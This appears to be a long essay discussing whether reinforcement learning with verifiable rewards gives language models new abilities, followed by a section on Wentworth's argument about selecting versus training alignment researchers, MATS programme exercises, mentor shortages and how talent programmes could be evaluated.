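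There is no sharp line between making an existing solution likelier and creating a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the ceiling on what it could produce depends mostly on how many attempts someone can make. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256. If it does, and training then raises the success rate to 1 in 50, the problem will almost certainly count as newly solvable, although training has only made an existing solution 20 times likelier, a gain of about four bits. A gain of 30 bits would also be only a change in probability, but it would turn a solution that nobody could find by sampling into a routine one, and most people would call that a new ability.

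Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. In a typical run, the model attempts each problem eight times. If even one attempt succeeds, the problem is almost certain to be solvable in 256 attempts, so further training on it can't raise pass@256 but can still narrow the range of answers the model gives. They found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the original model had failed 256 times, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Their modified method, which concentrates on problems the model has not yet solved, avoided this loss on all four benchmarks.

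Two works from November 2026 agree with Yue and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that RLVR "does not expand" what a model can do. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined a small model at 13 points during training and found that its internal representation of arithmetic mistakes hardly changed.

| Study and model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
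|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, standard method (GRPO) | MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% (256) |
| Same model and method | AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% (256) |
| Same model, modified method | AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 9.9% | 53.3% → 63.3% (256) |
| *What Broke & Why*, Qwen3-14B | – | up 2.1 points | 66.7% → 63.3% (64) |
| Bangera and Gupta, OLMo-2-1B | GSM8K | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% (256) |

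Some of these differences amount to only a few problems. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the modified method's gain of ten points is three problems. Bangera and Gupta measured pass@256 on 128 problems, and the rise they found is also three problems. They take it as proof that the knowledge was already there, but by Yue and colleagues' standard it would be, if anything, slight evidence of expansion. The high starting figure supports Bangera and Gupta's reading better than the rise does, although it comes from a checkpoint 200 steps into training.

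### The first success

RLVR is more like the plant breeder than the employer, because each update changes the model that makes the next attempts, so the pool isn't fixed in advance. But the process needs a success to build on. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the model made about 160 attempts at each training problem over the whole run. If its success rate on a problem had stayed at one in a million, it would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of solving that problem even once.

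*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit of the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for LLMs, which compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. When every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chen and colleagues avoided this by penalising failed attempts directly. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Ruling out wrong approaches can evidently help, at least when a right one is not too rare.

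Cai and colleagues gave the model outside help instead. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve, trained it briefly on a stronger model's solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation, since the new solutions came from a teacher.

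Other researchers report that models can gain new abilities without a teacher. Liu and colleagues argued in ProRL (2025) that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve if it runs for long enough. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the order of training matters too. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but after the model had studied written solutions to the same questions, it mainly improved pass@1. The proposed explanation is that the written solutions had already supplied what the model would otherwise have had to discover. If so, some experiments found no new abilities because earlier training had already taught them.

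## Selecting and training alignment researchers

Wentworth argues that training scales much better than selection, and he has a theory of why schools and companies still don't do a lot of it. To train people systematically, an institution needs a test, both to tell whether the training is working and to convince anyone else that it worked. But an institution with a test can use it to find people who already have the skill. When only a few bits of selection are needed, that is probably easier than working out how to teach the skill.

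The theory implies that a skill is hard both to select for and to teach without a reliable test for it. This is awkward for alignment research, where judgements of junior people are noisy.

### Trainees who leave

Readers of *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* suggested a simpler reason: trained staff leave. One wrote that US corporations did a lot of paid training until about 1980, then turned to hiring graduates because so many new employees left soon after their training. Another pointed out that a person with one-in-a-million skills costs the same to employ whether the company found them or trained them, so a company that trains pays for the training on top of the full salary. The Navy SEALs can train people intensively because a SEAL can't simply quit. Some bootcamps recover the cost of training by taking a share of their graduates' wages.

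This should matter less in alignment, where charities pay for much of the training. A charity that wants more alignment research still benefits when a trainee leaves for another organisation in the field.

The reader who brought up the SEALs also thought that Wentworth's theory fails to explain schools. If a school could show that people arrive with a score of X and leave three weeks later with X+Y, it would find customers at $5,000 each, provided the skill were valuable and the gain large. A test would therefore help such a school. But some of the gain might not come from the teaching, because people usually do better the second time they take a test. And if the school admits people with low scores, some of them were just unlucky on the day and will improve without any teaching. Customers would need to see how similar people did without the course.

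### What training can change

A more basic objection is that adults can't improve much. One commenter argued that genes largely fix people's abilities by the time they are ready to work, and that the brain learns much more slowly after 25, though the commenter called this a "half-remembered" view of the research. Even if genes explain most of the present differences between people, that doesn't limit what a new kind of teaching could do. People also train for difficult jobs even after 25, as many doctors do when they finish their specialist training in their thirties. The objection is stronger for general mental ability (g), but Wentworth already treats g as mostly untrainable in his model, and his argument requires only that the other skills be teachable.

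Several readers preferred to select for a few bits and train the rest. This can work well when a project needs five independent skills at the top-1-in-32 level, as in the earlier illustration, where testing each candidate takes an hour and training each skill takes 2,000 hours.

| Skills selected for | Hours of testing | Hours of training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 32 | 8,000 | 8,032 |
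| 2 | 1,024 | 6,000 | 7,024 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 4,000 | 36,768 |
| 5 | 33.5 million | 0 | 33.5 million |

Of the five skills, selecting for two and training the other three takes the least time. The two selected for should be the hardest to teach. If three of the five can't be taught, the project is in trouble.

Selecting for speed of learning, which one reader thought varies widely between people, may be even better. If one person in 32 learns twice as fast as the rest, selecting for that alone and then teaching all five skills takes 5,032 hours. The same reader noted that a test of exactly the skills a job needs is a poor way to find fast learners, because it mostly rewards people who have already studied those subjects. A broader test would be better when most of the skill will come from later training.

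Wentworth thought apprenticeship was the best place to start. He was replying to a reader who had noticed that outstanding researchers tend to come from the same few mentors. The reader reasoned that these mentors must be teaching something, since they can't choose from unlimited PhD candidates. The mentors may also just attract the best candidates.

In support, Wentworth cited Benjamin Bloom's "two-sigma" finding from the 1980s, that one-to-one tutoring works about two standard deviations better than "basically anything else in education". This overstates the finding, which compared tutoring with ordinary classroom teaching, and later trials of school tutoring have mostly found much smaller gains. A gain of two standard deviations would take a median pupil to the level of the top 1 in 44, which is worth about 4.5 bits, while a gain of 0.4 standard deviations would take the pupil only to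 about the top third, worth half a bit. School tutoring also covers material that the tutor already understands, which alignment research often does not.

### Three weeks of exercises

Wentworth tried out his ideas in the summer of 2022 at MATS, a programme in which aspiring alignment researchers work with experienced mentors. *MATS Models* describes the exercises he used. In one, a participant reads the abstract of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field and stops after each sentence to invent a concrete example of what it might mean. A partner is supposed to complain whenever the example is too vague, but Wentworth found that practically nobody complains enough.

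In another exercise, which Wentworth calls the game tree of alignment, participants list strategies for aligning AI, how each would fail, ways to patch the failures, and then how the patches would fail. The purpose is to notice which difficulties keep coming back. He thinks most newcomers waste years on dead ends or minor problems because they don't know these difficulties. About 15 people did the exercise together in one enormous document, which many of them found unmanageable.

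Participants told Wentworth the exercises were valuable, but he admitted he didn't know how often to repeat them or whether the skills would last. The training took three weeks of a three-month programme. To produce researchers with skills like his own, he thought he would need "more like a year". Most of the extra time would go on technical study and practice with famously hard problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems, including the Collatz conjecture. He insisted that trainees had to try to solve the problem outright, because aiming only for "progress" would defeat the purpose.

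Wentworth was more positive about how the programme changed people's choice of research. He guessed that newcomers usually take about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work, and that the summer had saved the median participant about three of those years. He based this estimate on how good their project ideas seemed to him, and called it very tentative. He was also judging people he had taught, who after a summer with him would probably propose projects he liked.

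A participant in a later six-week version kept a daily record, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The group met four days a week, usually for about an hour, so the workshops totaled perhaps 24 to 48 hours. The participant enjoyed the course and found several exercises worth repeating, particularly one on learning a mathematical topic just out of reach and explaining it in writing. But the participant and some others found a week of experiments on a small neural network too hard and didn't get very far.

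Wentworth replied that many of the exercises had needed more time. He also thought he had badly run the conjecture workshop, in which participants turn an intuitive idea into a mathematical claim. He had run it before with people selected differently, and this group needed different help. Many of them defined a concept precisely but never made a claim about it. So even a good exercise may have to change with the people who take it, which makes training harder to scale than the hours alone suggest.

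### Three people instead of one

Wentworth assumes in his essay that a hard project needs one person with all the skills, but at MATS he put people into teams of three. Each team had a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helps the theorist put vague ideas into words and then writes up the team's work. He used teams because he thought people with even two of these skills are hard to find.

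Far less searching is needed when independent skills are divided among several people. Finding three people who are each in the top 1 in 32 at a different skill takes about 96 tests, while finding one person who is that good at all three takes about 32,768.

Wentworth thinks, however, that only about three people can actively work on the same thing at once, and that in a larger group somebody is usually just watching. If a project needs ten such skills, two members of a three-person team must have three each and the third must have four. Finding these three people takes about 1.1 million tests, which is far fewer than the 10^15 needed to find one person with all ten skills, but still many more than any employer can manage.

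The members also have to understand one another's work. Wentworth encourages everyone to do every job some of the time but makes each person responsible only for making sure their own job gets done. In effect, the team selects each member for one skill and trains them a little in the other two.

### Later verdicts on training

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong and posts there as Raemon, later reviewed Wentworth's essay and called it "Big if true". He thought that earlier training programmes in AI safety and in rationality (the study of how to think and decide better) had worked mostly by selection. Instructors at one of them, the Center for Applied Rationality, had complained to him that they only found people who already had the spark, though Arnold believed that these people had still improved there. He also rated schools more highly than Wentworth did, estimating that 10 to 15% of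 what he learned at secondary school was relevant to his career, as was about half of what he learned at a trade school for computer animation. He was fairly hopeful about Wentworth's own training, but expected to wait another couple of years to find out whether it had worked.

Arnold then tried to build better training himself. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), he argued that hard things are hard because people get poor feedback on them, so a trainer should mainly provide better feedback. He began with physics puzzles that need little mathematics. The solver works on a puzzle until 95% confident of the answer, checks it, and then asks what way of thinking would have led to it sooner.

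Arnold also sketched a proper experiment, in which participants would spend a few months on difficult problems from several unrelated fields, in random order. If people did better on a type of problem when it came late in the programme than when it came early, they would have learned something that carries over between fields. Wentworth's argument requires something very close to this, because nobody can practise in advance on a problem that nobody understands.

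After a year of workshops, Arnold had not run a randomised trial. Some critics asked him why, and others said that a real one would cost too much. He still thought a trial was the right goal, but he now cared more about helping people tell whether the training improved their daily work, since a trial gives only an average for some group. His approach suits someone deciding whether to attend, but a funder choosing between more training and more recruitment needs the average.

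Years after the essay appeared, a commenter asked what had become of this work, mentioning Arnold, and said that nearly everyone who had tried to work out how to train people seemed to have given up. A reply, probably from Arnold, said that training works but takes "10x more investment than it seems like it should". A tenfold increase hardly matters when skills are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, though, training only becomes faster than selection at around twenty skills, where it takes 40,000 hours and selection takes roughly 46,000. A tenfold increase would raise that training time to 400,000 hours.

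### Recruiting physicists

By December 2024 Wentworth had largely given up on short courses. His post *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that matter, like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. He blames selection for part of this. A newcomer who takes on a hard problem has nothing to show for it and soon leaves, while one who takes on an easy problem gets results and more funding. He also thinks people flinch away from hard problems when they see no way to start.

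In Wentworth's experience, the people who see a way to start are mostly physicists. He recommends recruiting people with about the ability and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc", though not necessarily the degree, which he doesn't have himself. He tried training people instead and concluded that "there just isn't a substitute for years of technical study".

This is less of a reversal than it looks, because a field that recruits physicists is selecting people whom universities have already spent about a decade training. The skill still comes from training, but somebody else pays for it. Wentworth no longer expects a short programme to fill the gap, though, and even the year he suggested in 2022 now looks optimistic. His evidence is thin. He mentions attendees of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as people who could see routes into the hard problems. They had chosen to attend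 a conference on those problems, so they may not be typical of physicists.

One reviewer judged the post harmful on balance. The reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of MATS participants, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems that people can make progress on. The reviewer added that most work in many fields is poor and that a few people do good work anyway, and did not find "recruit smarter people" an interesting solution. A more favourable reviewer liked the account of flinching but thought researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem.

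Both reviewers disagree with Wentworth about what a good alignment researcher does. If experienced people can't agree on that, they will not agree on a test for it either, and each will select and train for something different.

### Many applicants and few mentors

Weronika Żurek, who gathered the available evidence on hiring in April 2026 for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. That is about five bits of selection, on top of whatever selection took place when people decided to apply. Żurek still expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish such programmes in 2026.

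Five bits of selection on scores, which means taking about the top 3% of applicants, selects much less strongly for quality. Those applicants' scores average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If the selection process has a validity of 0.4, close to the figure for structured interviews, their average quality is only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, a level that about 18% of all applicants reach. The validity could well be lower, because some fellowships receive thousands of applications for each cohort and have little time to read each one. Żurek also notes that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. With tests this noisy, they must be turning away many applicants who are as good as those they accept, though their organisers evidently think they have run out of good ones.

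Fellows who finish then face a shortage of supervisors. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations lack senior researchers who can mentor junior ones. Organisations have so little time for supervision that they hire only people who need hardly any. Interviewees most valued research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and judge how much to take on, and said it was the hardest skill to teach. They expected AI to reduce demand for junior people who mainly carry out other people's ideas, and to increase demand for judgement.

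Wentworth counts the time it takes to train someone, but his comparison leaves out that a good mentor's time is much scarcer than a student's. A field short of mentors has to take them away from research to train anyone.

The mentor shortage can ease over time because some trainees become mentors. If each mentor produced one new mentor every three years, and none quit, 100 mentors would become 1,600 in twelve years. That growth would help little if, as some people think, the field has only a few years left to do its work.

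Employers also told MATS Research that they use fellowships to observe candidates. Some said that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people, adding about two bits of selection. This fits Wentworth's theory, which predicts that once employers can use a training programme as a test, some will want more testing and less training.

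### Do the programmes work?

An evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes in 2026. At least $70 million had gone into such programmes, but none of the 17 had published a comparison with people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their results. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants.

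MATS, one of the more open programmes, surveyed its former participants. Of the 46% who answered, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, and the auditor observed that people this motivated might well have entered the field anyway. Graduates of programmes that accept very few applicants are likely to do well even if the programmes teach them nothing.

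Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, including some who would have got there eventually. MATS therefore picks the strongest applicants it can. He rejected a suggestion to admit one cohort partly by lottery. He argued that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that a weaker cohort could do real damage when AI may be only a few years from matching human abilities. He added that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He supported independent evaluation in principle, and said that the funder Coefficient Giving had examined MATS in detail but had not published its findings.

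The auditor proposes comparing the later careers of applicants who scored just above a programme's cutoff with those of applicants who scored just below it. The difference between two such applicants is mostly luck. If the two groups were about equally good when they applied, a later gap between their careers would show what the programme added. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, needs no lottery. Programmes already score their applicants, and the comparison can use past ones, so no mentor has to accept anyone different. The noise that makes selection unreliable also makes the groups near the cutoff more alike, which helps the comparison.

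The main difficulty is that cohorts are small. MATS had 60 fellows in a cohort, and some other programmes had 30 or fewer. Suppose 60% of narrowly accepted applicants and 40% of narrowly rejected ones were working in AI safety 18 months later. Even a simple comparison would need nearly 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or nearly 400 if the figures were 60% and 50%. The programmes would therefore have to pool their data. Many of the rejected applicants would also have joined another fellowship in the meantime, which would make the gap smaller.

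Another objection is that the comparison covers only borderline applicants, while most of a programme's value may come from one or two exceptional people. The auditor answered that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help, but nobody has the data to settle this.

Jobs are the wrong measure for testing Wentworth's argument because employers treat a place on a competitive fellowship as a sign of quality. Someone narrowly accepted could get a job that someone narrowly rejected did not, even if neither had learned anything. Kidd mentioned that a panel of experts might assess the research that fellows produce by the end of a programme. If the panel also assessed work by people who were narrowly rejected, without knowing who had been a fellow, the comparison could show whether the fellows had become better researchers.
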